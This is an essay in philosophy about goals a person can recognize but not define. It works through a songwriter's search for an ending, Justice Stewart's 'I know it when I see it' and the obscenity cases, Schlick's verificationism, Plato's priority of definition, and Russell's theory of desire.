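# Goals we can recognize but not define

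## What is it to have a goal you could recognize but not define?

People often want something that they cannot define but expect to recognize, such as the right ending for a song, a good life, or a just society. Philosophers have asked whether such a goal is a goal for anything in particular, given that the person who has it cannot say what would achieve it. Psychologists have studied the related question of how people sort things into categories without definitions, and how consistent their sorting is.

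Suppose a songwriter has finished a song except for the last eight notes of the melody. She tries out endings at the piano for a week and rejects several dozen. When her bandmate asks what she is looking for, she can tell him that the notes have to fit the last line of the lyric, lie within her vocal range and work over the chords she already has. But many of the endings she rejected did all of that, and she can't say what was wrong with them except that they weren't right. She is sure she will know the right one when she hears it.

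The *content* of the songwriter's goal is what she is aiming for. It determines which outcomes would achieve the goal, whether or not anyone has come across one yet. A *criterion* is a general condition that someone can state and that an outcome must meet to count as success. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours has a criterion that fully determines success, and anyone with a clock can apply it. The songwriter has criteria too (lyric, range, chords), but far more endings meet them than she would accept. To choose among those endings, she relies on a *recognitional capacity*, an ability to tell whether a case is an instance of something when it comes up, without having to state why.

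The *extension* of a concept is the set of things to which it applies. The extension of "eight-note melody" is enormous and easy to describe, while the extension of "right ending for this song" might contain one melody, five, or none. If it contains none, the songwriter will fail, but her goal would still have content. Someone looking for the largest prime number has a definite goal, even though no number achieves it. The deeper worry about the songwriter is that nothing settles whether any given melody is right, so there is no fact about the extension for her to discover.

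Her behavior so far does not remove that worry. She has rejected everything she judged this week, and a person who was going to reject everything forever would have done the same.

### Justice Stewart's sentence

The best-known statement of her position comes from Justice Potter Stewart in *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, a 1964 obscenity case in which the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a state could punish a man for showing a film. Nico Jacobellis, who managed a movie theater in Cleveland Heights, Ohio, had shown Louis Malle's *The Lovers*, about a woman who leaves her husband and family for another man. According to the Court, Ohio objected almost entirely to one love scene in the last reel. Three judges convicted Jacobellis on two counts and fined him a total of $2,500.

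The Court already had a rough test for obscenity. In *Roth v. United States* (1957), it held that the Constitution does not protect obscene material and told judges to ask whether the average person, applying the community's current standards, would find that the material's dominant theme appeals to "prurient interest", roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex. By 1964 the justices disagreed about what this meant. Six voted to reverse the conviction, but no opinion had the support of more than two justices.

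Stewart wrote in his one-paragraph opinion that the Court in *Roth* had been "trying to define what may be indefinable". He concluded that criminal law in this area could reach only "hard-core pornography". He declined to define that term further and said that perhaps he could never do so intelligibly. "But I know it when I see it," he wrote, and the film in this case "is not that."

Stewart took a step toward defining obscenity by limiting what the law could punish to hard-core pornography, though people usually remember the sentence as a refusal to define obscenity at all. He did not go on to define hard-core pornography. Chief Justice Earl Warren, who dissented, asked who could define "hard core pornography" with any greater clarity than "obscenity". That is a fair question, but it applies to definitions generally. A definition explains a word with other words, and eventually the person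 giving it has to rely on the listener to see what the last of those words apply to.

People also tend to forget that Stewart used the phrase to rule the film *out*. It can be much easier to judge that something falls outside a category than that it falls inside. Someone who has no idea where red shades into orange can still say that a lemon isn't red. *The Lovers* seems to have been a similarly easy case. Justice Arthur Goldberg described the love scene as so fleeting that only a censor's warning would make an audience notice it. So the case shows little about how well Stewart could have judged works near the edge of the category. Like the songwriter, he ruled something out without describing anything that would qualify. His footnotes list four earlier decisions of the Court, which he took to support his limit "by negative implication", and one New York case for comparison.

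Stewart later complained that the line might become his epitaph, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Jacobellis v. Ohio*.

### What a theater manager could do with it

The legal scholar Paul Gewirtz defended the phrase in a 1996 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. He thought it was worth reflecting on because it drew attention to the nonrational elements in how judges decide, which he argued deserve more attention and acceptance than they usually get. Even Warren's dissent lends this some support. Warren observed that lawyers had used the word "negligence" for centuries without defining it except in the most general way, and that courts had still worked with it reasonably well. If he was right, a judge who cannot define a category is not necessarily judging at random.

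Critics usually complain that the phrase gives other people nothing to follow. The Mises Institute's *I know it when I see it* describes a police officer who stops a driver on a road with no posted speed limit and explains that he can't define speeding but knows it when he sees it. A theater manager was in much the same position as the driver. He had to choose his films before any justice had watched them, and Stewart, however good his judgment, could judge a film only after seeing it.

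In *Grove Press v. Gerstein*, a Florida obscenity case that the U.S. Supreme Court also decided in 1964, Stewart voted to reverse, citing only the reasons he had given in *Jacobellis*. Those reasons mention no feature of the film in that case. A careful reader of both cases would learn that two works fall outside the category but would have to guess why.

Things got worse in 1967, when the Court began to reverse convictions without explanation whenever at least five justices, each applying a separate test, found the material protected. It disposed of 31 cases this way. In 1973 Justice William Brennan, joined by Stewart himself, attacked the results in a dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*. The justices had assumed that they knew obscenity on sight, Brennan wrote, but they were "manifestly unable to describe it in advance" except in terms too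 elusive to mark off what the Constitution protects. Booksellers therefore had no fair warning of what the law forbade, and fear of guessing wrong could deter people from lawful speech. Lower courts that studied the Court's decisions carefully could still end up confused, because nobody could be certain that a work was obscene until five justices had said so.

On the same day the majority tried to supply what was missing. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973) concerned a man who had mailed sexually explicit advertising brochures, unrequested, to a restaurant in Newport Beach. Chief Justice Warren Burger complained that the practice of unexplained reversals had turned the Court into "an unreviewable board of censorship for the 50 States", and he undertook to formulate more concrete standards. Five justices agreed on a test with three parts, and a work counts as obscene only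 if it meets all of them:

- the average person, going by contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest;
- the work shows or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and state law specifically defines that conduct;
- the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

This is a criterion, or at least the outline of one. Its most useful part for a theater manager is the requirement that state law define the conduct, because he can read the law before he books the film. The rest still depends on recognition. A juror has to see that a scene is patently offensive or that a novel has serious value, and Brennan thought the meaning of such terms varies with the "experience, outlook, and even idiosyncrasies" of whoever applies them. The old category also remains. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's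 *Obscenity and Pornography*, *Miller* allows a conviction only where the material depicts "patently offensive hard core sexual conduct".

Brennan also considered an easily applied rule, that any depiction of human sexual organs falls outside constitutional protection. He rejected it because it would let states suppress a vast range of literary, scientific and artistic masterpieces. To reject it on that ground, he needed some sense of which works a good rule should protect, and he cannot have got that from a definition of obscenity, since he thought no available definition was adequate. The songwriter does something similar when her bandmate suggests that the ending should come to rest on the song's home note. She plays him three endings that do, and all three are wrong. Both she and Brennan test a proposed criterion against something they have not stated. This is some evidence that there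 is something to test against, though a skeptic can reply that a mere feeling of dislike would be enough to produce the same behavior.

### Four claims in one phrase

Part of the trouble with "I know it when I see it" is that a speaker can use it to claim several different things:

- that the goal has content, so that something settles which outcomes would achieve it;
- that the speaker knows what that content is;
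- that the speaker can pursue the goal, and need not simply wait for luck to deliver it;
- that other people can check the speaker's verdict.

Much of the argument over Stewart's sentence comes from confusing these. Gewirtz defended a judge's reliance on something other than explicit reasoning, which bears on whether the judge can know. Brennan was concerned with everyone else. He left open, in a footnote, whether a class of obscene speech exists, and argued only that nobody could define it clearly enough for a criminal law. So one could agree with Gewirtz that intuition has a proper place in judging and with Brennan that people should not go to jail because of it.

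A person can pursue a goal without fully knowing what it is. Suppose the songwriter played the right eight notes late on Tuesday, on a piano with a flat string, and rejected them. If it makes sense to call that a mistake, then her judgments do not determine which ending is right. They are her best evidence about it, but they can be wrong. Stewart could have misjudged a film in the same way, for instance by watching it in a bad mood.

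Someone can recognize a goal without being able to pursue it. Even if Stewart did know hard-core pornography when he saw it, he used that knowledge only after others had made and shown a film and a prosecutor had objected. His sentence would not have helped a director who wanted to know how far a scene could go, and it is not clear that Stewart could have helped in person. The songwriter is better placed because she can write new endings herself and freely discard them. But that advantage depends on her ability to play and the tunes she knows as well as on her ear, and how far it takes her depends on how many endings there are to try. Her bandmate knows less about the goal than she does, but he can pursue it too if he keeps playing things for her to judge.

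Whether other people can check the verdict is another separate question. Nobody can check the songwriter's verdict beyond the few criteria she has stated, but this does little harm because the song is hers. Stewart's colleagues and the public could not check his either, which mattered more because a man's conviction depended on the vote. Conversely, everyone could check verdicts under the rule about sexual organs, but those verdicts would often be wrong. Agreement is also different from checking. In those 31 unexplained reversals, at least five justices reached the same result by separate tests. They may have recognized a common category, or they may have had different things in mind.

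The claim that the goal has content is the hardest to establish from the outside. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who dissented in *Jacobellis*, suspected that the matter came down to "how particular challenged material happens to strike the minds of jurors or judges". If that were entirely true, Stewart knew only how the film had struck him, and there was nothing further for him to be right or wrong about. The songwriter might be in the same state. She feels that she is looking for something, works at it, and confidently rejects attempts, but she may only be restless and may settle for whatever she happens to be playing when the mood lifts.

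Whether recognition can give a goal content is therefore the main question, and the other three claims depend on the answer. If nothing determines which ending is right, the songwriter has nothing to know, her search cannot bring her closer to anything, and a second listener has nothing to check. It is less clear that content depends on knowledge, pursuit and checking, since a goal might have content that its owner misjudges, cannot reach and cannot share. Still, any evidence of content would have to come from those three. It would be some evidence if she gave the same verdict on the same notes a month later, if her attempts seemed to her to be getting closer, or if a friend who knew the song picked the same ending unprompted. If no such evidence were possible even in principle, it would be hard to say how her goal differed from no goal at all, which is why some philosophers have demanded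 a method of verification before they will grant that a question or a goal means anything.

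## Is a goal empty if no one can say what would achieve it?

The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who met around Moritz Schlick in the 1920s and 1930s, pressed this demand hardest. They held a form of *verificationism*, the view that a statement has meaning only if there is, in principle, a way to find out whether it is true, and a question only if there is, in principle, a way to find its answer. They were mostly attacking metaphysics, but their view also casts doubt on any goal whose owner cannot say what would achieve it. A much older argument, which readers have found in Plato's dialogues, raises a different problem for such goals. If a person cannot define what she is looking for, it is hard to see how she would know she had found it.

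### Schlick's unanswerable questions

Schlick (1935), in *Unanswerable Questions*, wanted to reassure people who believed that humans can never know the most important truths. He admitted that many questions will never be answered, such as how much Homer weighed when he wrote the first line of the *Iliad*, or what Plato did at eight in the morning on his fiftieth birthday. He also thought nobody would ever learn whether a three-inch piece of silver in the shape of a fish lies on the far side of the moon.

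It is *empirically* impossible to answer these questions, meaning that only accidental circumstances prevent it. Nobody weighed Homer, and his body is gone. The moon is far away and keeps the same side toward the earth. Schlick was sure that no one would ever travel around it. Three astronauts did so in 1968, but his mistake if anything helps his case, because people understood the question about the silver fish just as well before the trip as after it. He argued that even a law of nature is only an empirical obstacle, as long as someone can say how the law would have to differ for us to find the answer.

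A question would be *logically* impossible to answer if no change in the circumstances or the laws of nature could make it answerable. Schlick denied that such questions exist. He claimed that when people explain what a question means, they always end up describing how to find its answer. To explain the question about Homer's weight, for example, one describes how to weigh a human body. Carrying out the procedure may be impossible, but it cannot be logically impossible, because nobody can describe something logically impossible. So if nobody could describe a way of finding the answer, nobody could explain the question either, and it would be "nothing but a nonsensical series of words with a question mark after them".

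Schlick's main example of such a series of words is "What is the nature of time?" A scientist could turn it into a question by listing possible answers and describing how to discover which of them is true. In Schlick's view, a philosopher who asks it without explaining it has done no better than someone who asks how much philosophy weighs.

Schlick said he had no room for a real proof. His argument depends almost entirely on the claim that explaining a question *always* comes down to describing how to find the answer. That is easy to believe about the question of how much Homer weighed, and Schlick generalized from cases like it.

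### From questions to goals

A year later, Schlick's *Meaning and verification* applied the same reasoning to a wish. A friend asks him to find a country where the sky is three times as blue as in England. Schlick would not know how to grant this, because English has no rule for combining a number with the name of a color. The request looks like a wish but means nothing until the friend says which physical conditions of the sky he wants the phrase to describe.

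One can build a similar argument about the songwriter:

1. If her goal has content, then the question "Which endings would achieve it?" has an answer, even if the answer is "none of them".
2. That question has meaning only if someone could, in principle, describe a way of finding the answer.
3. No one could describe such a way, because no one can say what would make an ending right.
4. So the question has no meaning and no answer, and her goal has no content.

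This argument assumes that a goal has no content beyond what a meaningful question can ask about. But Schlick's claims are about sentences, and people can want things they can't put into a sentence. A hungry baby wants milk well before it can ask for any. The friend may also have already had a particular sky in mind, perhaps one he remembers from a holiday, and described it badly. Schlick wrote that the wish, once explained, would become meaningful "for me", meaning the person who had to carry it out.

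The logicians Lennart Åqvist and Jaakko Hintikka treated a question as a request for knowledge, as Kügler describes in *On the Pragmatics of Unanswerable Questions*. Someone who asks who wrote the song "Desolation Row" wants to know who wrote it. If Åqvist and Hintikka were right, every question expresses a goal, and Schlick's argument covers at least the goal of knowing something. It does not obviously cover other goals. The songwriter wants an ending, and she would be happy to stumble on the right one without learning why it is right.

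The argument also assumes that if no one can say what would make an ending right, no one can describe a way of finding the right ending. But anyone can explain how to find the tallest person in a crowd without knowing what that person looks like. The songwriter can also describe a way of finding her ending. Someone plays her endings, one after another, until she says yes.

### Is "show me candidates" a method?

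Schlick accepted *ostensive* definitions as well as definitions in words. An ostensive definition explains a word by putting it to use, most simply by pointing at something and saying the word. Parents teach a child "blue" by showing the child blue things. No one can point at "because" or "again", so children learn those words from the situations in which people use them. Definitions in words have to stop somewhere, as Warren's challenge to Stewart showed, and Schlick concluded that all understanding ultimately depends on ostensive definitions.

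Schlick also didn't think that people must be able to picture what they are talking about. While writing the paper, he tried and failed to imagine a capital G in German print. He said he could still talk sense about the letter and knew he would recognize it if he saw it. He also took a broad view of what counts as a method of verification, and he included waiting. He said one could verify a statement about the future by waiting for the event, and verify that one will survive death by waiting until one dies.

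By these standards, playing candidates to the songwriter looks like a good method. If her range covers twelve pitches and we ignore rhythm, there are 12⁸ possible eight-note endings, or about 430 million. Playing them all at ten seconds each, without breaks, would take about 136 years. She cannot do that, but this impossibility, like that of weighing Homer, does not count against the method.

However, Schlick had seen the German G many times, and printers had long ago settled what counts as one, so any German reader could correct him if he picked out the wrong letter. Nobody has settled what counts as the right ending for this song. Schlick also denied that people can utter a sentence first and find out its meaning later by trying different ways of checking it. He wrote that this treats meaning like a nut that a philosopher can get out of the sentence by cracking the shell. In his view, speakers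 have to lay down the rule for checking in advance, and if they don't, the resulting nonsense is their own fault.

The simplest rule the songwriter could lay down is that "right" means "I would accept it if I heard it". This gives her question a definite sense, and the 136-year session would answer it. But it also makes mistakes impossible. If she rejects eight notes on Tuesday because the piano has a flat string, under this rule they were not right. She could improve the rule by requiring that the piano be in tune, that she have slept well, and that she accept the ending on most of ten hearings. But she would choose those conditions because she thinks she hears better under them, which already assumes that there is something for her to hear.

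Schlick would probably reply that the rules of language are arbitrary and that the songwriter may choose any conditions she likes for calling the ending "right." This works for the friend who wants a bluer sky, since he can give an odd phrase any meaning he likes. But when the songwriter's bandmate suggested that the ending should come to rest on the home note, she thought he was wrong and did not consider herself free to adopt his suggestion as the meaning of "right."

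The American pragmatist C. I. Lewis set out a milder demand in *Experience and Meaning* (1934), a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He agreed with the Vienna Circle that whoever uses a concept should be able to say what in experience would show that it applies, but he put the requirement in terms of recognition. A physicist who believes that an electron is a sort of ultramicroscopic bullet does not need to know how anyone could ever observe one. He only needs to be able to recognize the observation if it came. If he couldn't, Lewis thought, he would be deceiving himself and talking nonsense.

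Lewis allowed the method of checking to be "rather sketchy" and the details of the expected experience to be indefinite. He thought some indefiniteness was normal when people think about real things. In 1934, people who believed the moon had a far side could not say whether it had mountains, although a real far side must either have mountains or lack them. Lewis wrote that anyone who checks such a belief expects to meet something he cannot anticipate.

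That fairly describes the songwriter at the piano, who is waiting for an experience whose details she cannot foresee and says she will know it when it comes. Schlick thought the line between meaning and nonsense was perfectly sharp, but Lewis saw a wide middle ground of ideas that have "at least some degree of meaningfulness", and her goal would fit there. His version still requires that she be able to recognize the ending, and her confidence does not guarantee that she can. She could feel just as sure as she does now even if she would reject all 430 million endings, or accept one at random when she got tired. Having this ability would be enough for Lewis, but he would want some reason to believe she has it.

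The word "right" raises a further difficulty. Lewis reports that Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Circle, considered the whole theory of value meaningless in the empirical sense, and that Schlick allowed people to ask what is "actually approved" but not what is absolutely worthy of approval. So a strict verificationist would let the songwriter ask which ending she would accept, but not which ending deserves to be accepted. The consequences are more serious for someone who wants a just society. She could ask which institutions people would endorse after living under them, but not whether they would be right to do so. Her goal would have content only as a goal about people's reactions, which many reformers would say is not what they want.

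### Falling in love with an answer

Schlick also offered a test for whether someone understands a question. The person must be able to decide, for any given statement, whether it would answer the question if it were true. In his encyclopedia article *Why?*, Paul Edwards (1967) argued against a similar claim, that a question makes sense only if the questioner knows what kind of answer he is looking for. Edwards agreed that someone who knows the outline of an answer has probably asked a meaningful question, but he denied the converse. Somebody might ask "What is the meaning of life?" without being able to say what kind of answer would be relevant, then fall in love for the first time and exclaim that he now has the answer.

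If this example works, it is stronger than the songwriter's case. She at least knows she is looking for eight notes, while the man in love recognizes a kind of answer he could not have described at all.

Schlick died in 1936, three decades before Edwards wrote, but his view that people give sentences their meaning rather than discover it provides the basis for a good reply. A verificationist can say that the man's words had no settled use until he fell in love. He then gave them one, perhaps "What would make my life feel worth living?", and the answer was the person he loved. It felt like a discovery because he came to the question and the answer together. Nothing in the story rules this out. If he had found religion instead, or won a chess tournament, he might have made the same announcement with the same conviction, and Edwards gives no reason to think he would have been mistaken.

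A defender of Edwards could add to the story. Suppose the man had already considered several answers, such as getting rich, becoming famous and passing on his genes, and had rejected them all without knowing why. After he falls in love, he can see that they were wrong because each would have left him alone with the result. This looks more like a discovery, because the new answer explains why he rejected the old ones, and a new stipulation would do that only by luck. But in this version the man always had some idea of what he was looking for, since he could tell that some answers would not do. Being able to tell that requires little understanding. As Kügler points out, most people who hear that the world exists because Michelangelo painted it will reject the answer as absurd or irrelevant, and not just as false. They can do this even if they have no idea what a good answer would be.

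So the verificationist can explain away the bare example, and in the fuller one the man had some idea of what he was looking for. But I don't think this fully vindicates Schlick.

The man had to fall in love before he could tell whether "to love someone" would answer his question. Until then, he might have shrugged at the suggestion. Schlick could treat the missing experience as one more empirical obstacle, like the distance to the moon. But then almost any string of words, even "How much does philosophy weigh?", might come to mean something to someone after a suitable experience, and his test would exclude very little.

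Kügler is more generous to the man. He argues that whether an answer is complete depends partly on who is asking. "Robert Allen Zimmerman" satisfactorily answers the question of who wrote "Desolation Row" only for someone who knows that this is Bob Dylan's original name. Even a simile can completely answer a metaphysical question if the questioner accepts it. This would mean that the man isn't talking nonsense. But it would also mean that he has his answer because he accepts it, so there is little he could have been right about.

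### A bet on an unwritten test

Verificationists could also relax their demand. "Google is a successful company" is a useful sentence, and most people would call it true, though hardly anyone could define success. Verificationists could read it as a prediction that Google would pass a test for success if people agreed on one, which they won't. A strict verificationist might instead dismiss the sentence as too vague to check. The test might look at profits, growth, the number of employees or how rich the founders have become. Two people who disagreed about Google could settle the question by choosing a formula and looking up the figures.

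On this reading, when the songwriter says an ending is right, she is betting that it would pass a test she would endorse if she ever worked one out. She does not need a criterion now. She can also be wrong, because she might accept an ending that would fail the test.

The bet on Google is safe because almost any sensible test would give the same result. A company that doubles its sales every year but has never made a profit is a harder case, because it would pass a test of growth and fail a test of profit. Two people betting on it could know every figure in its accounts and still reject each other's test, and then nothing would determine who had won. The songwriter may have the same problem. If every test she might endorse would pick the same ending, or the same three, her goal has definite content. But if the test she would endorse depends on which records she played that morning, her goal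 has only the content those tests share, which may only rule out some obviously bad endings.

The unwritten test also depends on recognition. If someone proposed a formula for success and Google failed it, most people would reject the formula rather than change their opinion of Google. Brennan likewise rejected the rule about sexual organs when he saw which books and paintings it would condemn. People would have to rely on their judgments of clear cases to choose the test, so the test cannot be what makes those judgments correct.

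### Why verificationism lost support

Verificationism had lost most of its supporters by the 1960s. A familiar objection is that it fails its own test. Nobody could verify by observation that a sentence has meaning only if someone can verify it, and the claim does not seem to be true by definition either. Schlick tried to avoid such trouble by saying that he had no theory and was only describing how people actually give sentences meaning in daily life and in science. But his description could still be inaccurate, because people seem to understand some sentences without any idea of how to check them.

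Lewis gave the example of another person's toothache. He could observe the swollen jaw but never the ache, because any ache he felt would be his own. He thought it still made sense to say that the other person was in pain, since he could imagine the pain. He concluded that a statement like this may be meaningful even if it is impossible to verify. Schlick answered that the obstacle is only empirical, because one can easily describe a world in which he feels pain whenever a friend's body is hurt. But in that world Schlick could still wonder whether the friend felt anything.

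Verificationists also struggled to say how much checking they required. If a statement needs conclusive proof to be meaningful, scientific laws are meaningless, because no number of observations can prove a law that covers every case. Looser requirements counted too many statements as meaningful. A. J. Ayer, who popularized the view in English, conceded in 1946 that his early version made every statement meaningful. Friedrich Waismann, a former member of the Circle, argued that no one can list in advance everything that would verify even an ordinary statement about a physical object.

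So the songwriter's goal is not empty merely because she cannot say how to check whether she has reached it. She still needs to give some reason to believe that it has content. If she admitted that no melody, no comparison between melodies and no later experience could bear on whether she had succeeded, neither she nor her bandmate would have any reason to think she was looking for anything. We can ask her for evidence without holding that her words are meaningless until she provides it.

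### Definitions first

The argument from Plato does not depend on verificationism. In several dialogues Socrates asks what some virtue is, finds fault with every definition offered, and seems to believe that he cannot know much else about the virtue until he can define it. Scholars call this the *priority of definition*, the principle that one cannot know which things are F without knowing what F is. In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates describes a rude acquaintance, really himself, who asks how he can know which speeches are beautiful when he cannot say what the beautiful is.

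In the *Meno*, Meno turns this into a puzzle about searching. He asks how Socrates will look for virtue when he does not know at all what it is, and how, if he comes across it, he will know that this is the thing he did not know. Stewart and the songwriter would say that they will recognize it. Meno could reply that they might feel they recognize the wrong thing, and that a person who does not know what she is looking for has nothing to compare what she finds with.

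In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach accused Socrates of committing a fallacy here. Wolfsdorf, in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, quotes the two propositions that Geach attributed to him, which come to this:

- (A) Nobody knows that they are using a term "T" correctly unless they can state a general test that separates the things that are T from everything else.
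- (B) Examples of T things do not help anyone work out what "T" means.

Geach thought (A) was plainly false, since people "know heaps of things" without being able to define the terms they use. He also thought (A) and (B) together would make inquiry hopeless. People can start from examples they agree on and look for a criterion that fits them, or start from an agreed criterion and use it to judge examples. But people who have neither do not know whether they mean the same thing by the word, and would learn from their discussion only by accident.

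Some scholars have tried to defend Socrates by attributing to him a weaker principle, that people need definitions only for difficult cases. Euthyphro, for example, is prosecuting his own father for the death of a hired laborer, and it seems reasonable to want a definition of holiness before doing that. Wolfsdorf argues that the texts support the strong principle, at least for virtues, and suggests why Socrates might have held it. Socrates tells Euthyphro that people can settle disagreements about number by arithmetic, about size by measuring and about weight by weighing, but that they have no such method for settling what is right and wrong. A definition would give them one. Schlick also worried about questions that come with no procedure for answering them, but he would have suspected that there were no answers to find, whereas Socrates kept looking for them.

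Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, replied that the principle is harmless given what Plato meant by knowledge. Prior argues that to have *episteme*, Plato's word for knowledge, one must be able to explain what one knows. It is therefore unsurprising that nobody can know in this sense that an act is courageous before they can explain what courage is. They may still believe it, truly and with good reason. In a passage that Wolfsdorf quotes, Prior compares the search for a definition to any other attempt at classification. One collects alleged examples, looks for a criterion, and then uses it to throw out the examples that never belonged. One need only be reasonably confident that some of the examples are genuine, without knowing that any particular one is.

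Plato also argues, near the end of the *Meno*, that a man who has the right opinion about the road to Larissa but has never traveled it will guide people there as well as a man who knows the way. Similarly, the songwriter does not need *episteme* to finish her song. If she correctly believes that an ending is right, she will have what she wanted. This answers much of Meno's puzzle, because people can begin a search with beliefs they cannot yet defend and correct them as they go.

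Wolfsdorf accepts that Socrates can search without knowledge, but he doesn't think this resolves Geach's worry. A scientist looking for a criterion can tolerate a few bad samples, but most must be genuine, or her criterion will describe the wrong thing. Socrates has no such collection. By Wolfsdorf's count, he and his companions examine twenty-five definitions in six dialogues, but he gathers examples and asks what they have in common only once, when the subject is courage. He mostly uses examples to refute definitions. When Charmides proposes that self-control is modesty, Socrates mentions a beggar to show that modesty is not always good. This refutes Charmides only if self-control *is* always good, which Socrates takes for granted. His companions usually accept such assumptions, which may be the most reasonable ones available, but Wolfsdorf finds no compelling reason in the dialogues to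 believe them.

The songwriter has a similar problem. She has dozens of endings that she considers wrong and none that she considers right. Even if all her rejections are correct, they do not show that any ending would be right. She does know other songs whose endings she and many other people love, and these may be the secure examples that Socrates lacked. But they are examples of good endings in general, and she wants the right one for this song. People who want a just society have much the same evidence, since they can point to many clear injustices but have no agreed example of a fully just society.

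None of this shows her goal is empty. The priority of definition is a claim about what people can know, and Socrates never doubted that there was something to know. Wolfsdorf describes him as assuming, for example, that all just people share a single character that makes them just, even if no one can define it. If the principle were true, the songwriter might have a definite goal and never know she had reached it.

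But Socrates only assumed that there was something to find, which doesn't explain what makes one ending to the songwriter's song right and another wrong. One possible answer is that her acceptance does, so the right ending is whichever one makes her stop searching, but Wittgenstein thought a similar account of desire was badly mistaken.

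## Is what you want simply whatever would make you stop looking?

Bertrand Russell came close to answering yes in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He thought that unease comes first and that a person wants whatever will end it. In his view, people usually reverse this order by supposing that someone first pictures a thing and wants it, and that the wanting then makes her uneasy and gets her moving.

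Russell relied heavily on animals, because nobody can ask an animal what it wants. A hungry animal is restless. It goes where it can often find food and sniffs around until it has eaten, and then it may go to sleep. Russell called a series of movements like this a *behavior-cycle*. The *purpose* of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally with a period of rest, and the animal *desires* that purpose for as long as the cycle lasts. These definitions don't require the animal to be thinking of food. A bird building its first nest can hardly foresee the chicks it will raise there, so Russell concluded that something must push it from each act to the next.

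He thought the same definitions fit human beings, who also have beliefs about what they want. He argued that these beliefs are often wrong because only experience can show what will stop a particular discomfort. People are seldom wrong about hunger, but he thought those with little sexual experience often misjudge what they desire.

Russell's theory fits the songwriter well. She has been restless for a week, can't say what would settle her, and expects to find out by hitting on it. The theory also gets rid of Meno's puzzle, because she doesn't need an idea of the ending to compare her attempts with. Which notes would quiet her is a fact about her, whether or not she ever plays them. The same theory covers Edwards's man, who fell in love and announced that he had found the meaning of life. He knew what he had been missing only once his restlessness stopped.

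The theory explains how people can get what they say they want and still be unhappy. Russell imagined a man whose lover has jilted him and hurt his vanity. He wants revenge but thinks himself too civilized for it, so he feels restless and decides that he wants to travel around the world. Believing this gives him a real desire to go. But the trip disappoints him until he hears that someone has jilted his former lover, and then he enjoys it. The songwriter may be making a similar mistake. If the second verse is what bothers her, she could write a fine ending and be no happier.

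### The punch

Suppose a man wants an apple, but somebody punches him in the stomach, and he loses his appetite and stops looking. Wittgenstein objected that, on an account like Russell's, the man had wanted the punch all along. The songwriter might also stop searching for an ending to her song if her record company dropped the album, but she wouldn't have found the ending she wanted. The objection is more serious for goals that many people share. A government could silence the demand for a just society by making everyone too frightened to ask for one, but nobody would say that the protesters had got what they wanted.

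Russell had used much the same argument himself. Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, found it in a 1913 work in which Russell criticized William James for explaining knowledge by what an idea leads to. Russell imagined setting out for the next street to look for his dog and falling into a coal cellar, where the dog had fallen too. He finds the dog, but no one would say he knew where it was. Griffin changes the story so that the dog is somewhere else. The fall still ends the search, so by Russell's later definition he wanted to fall into the cellar.

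Russell could partly answer this objection, because he allowed that death, an accident or another behavior-cycle could interrupt a cycle before it reached its purpose. A punch seems to count as an accident. But Griffin doubts that Russell can identify accidents without already knowing what the person wants. When a bottle slips from a thirsty man's hand and smashes, it is an accident because he wanted a drink. Judging only by his movements, someone could equally conclude that he wanted to drop a bottle on the floor. Russell said that purely physical laws take over in an accident, but they also take over when a bungee jumper falls, and the jumper jumps on purpose.

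Russell also wrote that a behavior-cycle *tends* to cause its result, and people who look for apples do not usually get punched. Griffin replies that an observer must know the man is looking for an apple before she can work out what such searches usually lead to. This defense also gives the wrong answer about people who are bad at their jobs. It implies, for example, that a police force that rarely catches anyone wants criminals to escape.

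The philosopher Peter Baumann, in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, thinks that Russell could at least rule out the punch. A desire can simply cease, as when someone gives up on having spaghetti carbonara. Russell could require that the search end in pleasure or relief, and that the person's own efforts bring this about. The second requirement rules out cases where a stranger makes the person happy by secretly putting something in her coffee. On the repaired theory, the songwriter would want whatever ending would leave her satisfied as a result of her search, which is much closer to what people mean when they say they will know it when they find it.

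### Ham and cheese

Even the repaired theory conflates two conditions that Baumann distinguishes. The *fulfillment condition* of a desire is the state of affairs that makes its content true, even if the person doesn't feel satisfied. The *satisfaction condition* is the state of affairs that actually ends the desire or the search, even if it isn't what she wanted.

In Baumann's example, Annie wants a ham sandwich. If she eats one but is still hungry or regrets her choice, she has fulfilled her desire without satisfying it. If she gets a cheese sandwich instead and enjoys it more than she would have enjoyed the ham, she is satisfied, but her desire for a ham sandwich is still unfulfilled. Wittgenstein pointed out that people sometimes say they wished for an apple but a pear satisfied them. As Russell used the word "wish", this makes no sense, because whatever satisfied them must have been what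 they wished for.

Russell is sometimes right, though. Suppose the songwriter tells her bandmate that she wants a cheerful ending, rejects every cheerful one he plays, and is delighted by a mournful one he plays by mistake. Most people would agree with Russell that she had misdescribed what she wanted, rather than say that she wanted a cheerful ending and got something nicer. Her rejections were evidence against "cheerful" even before she heard the mournful ending. Annie's case is different because she knew what she meant by a ham sandwich, and nothing she did beforehand suggested that she really wanted cheese.

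Wittgenstein thought that what a person wishes for now cannot depend on what she experiences later, since her wish may never come true. "A wish seems already to know what will or would satisfy it," he wrote, even when the thing does not exist yet. He gave an ordinary explanation for this, which Crane, in *Wittgenstein on intentionality and mental representation*, describes as a rule for using words. People use the same words to say what they wish for and what would fulfill the wish. "The wish to eat an apple" and "the wish that eating an apple would fulfill" describe the same wish, so nobody needs to find a further link between the wish and the apple.

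This works for the man who wants an apple because the word "apple" already has a settled use, so he and a greengrocer could agree on what counts as one. The songwriter can say just as truly that the right ending would fulfill her wish for the right ending, but this doesn't help her, because nobody has settled what counts as right. Wittgenstein gives her a good reason to deny that her later relief determines the content of her wish, if the wish already has content, but he gives her no reason to think it does.

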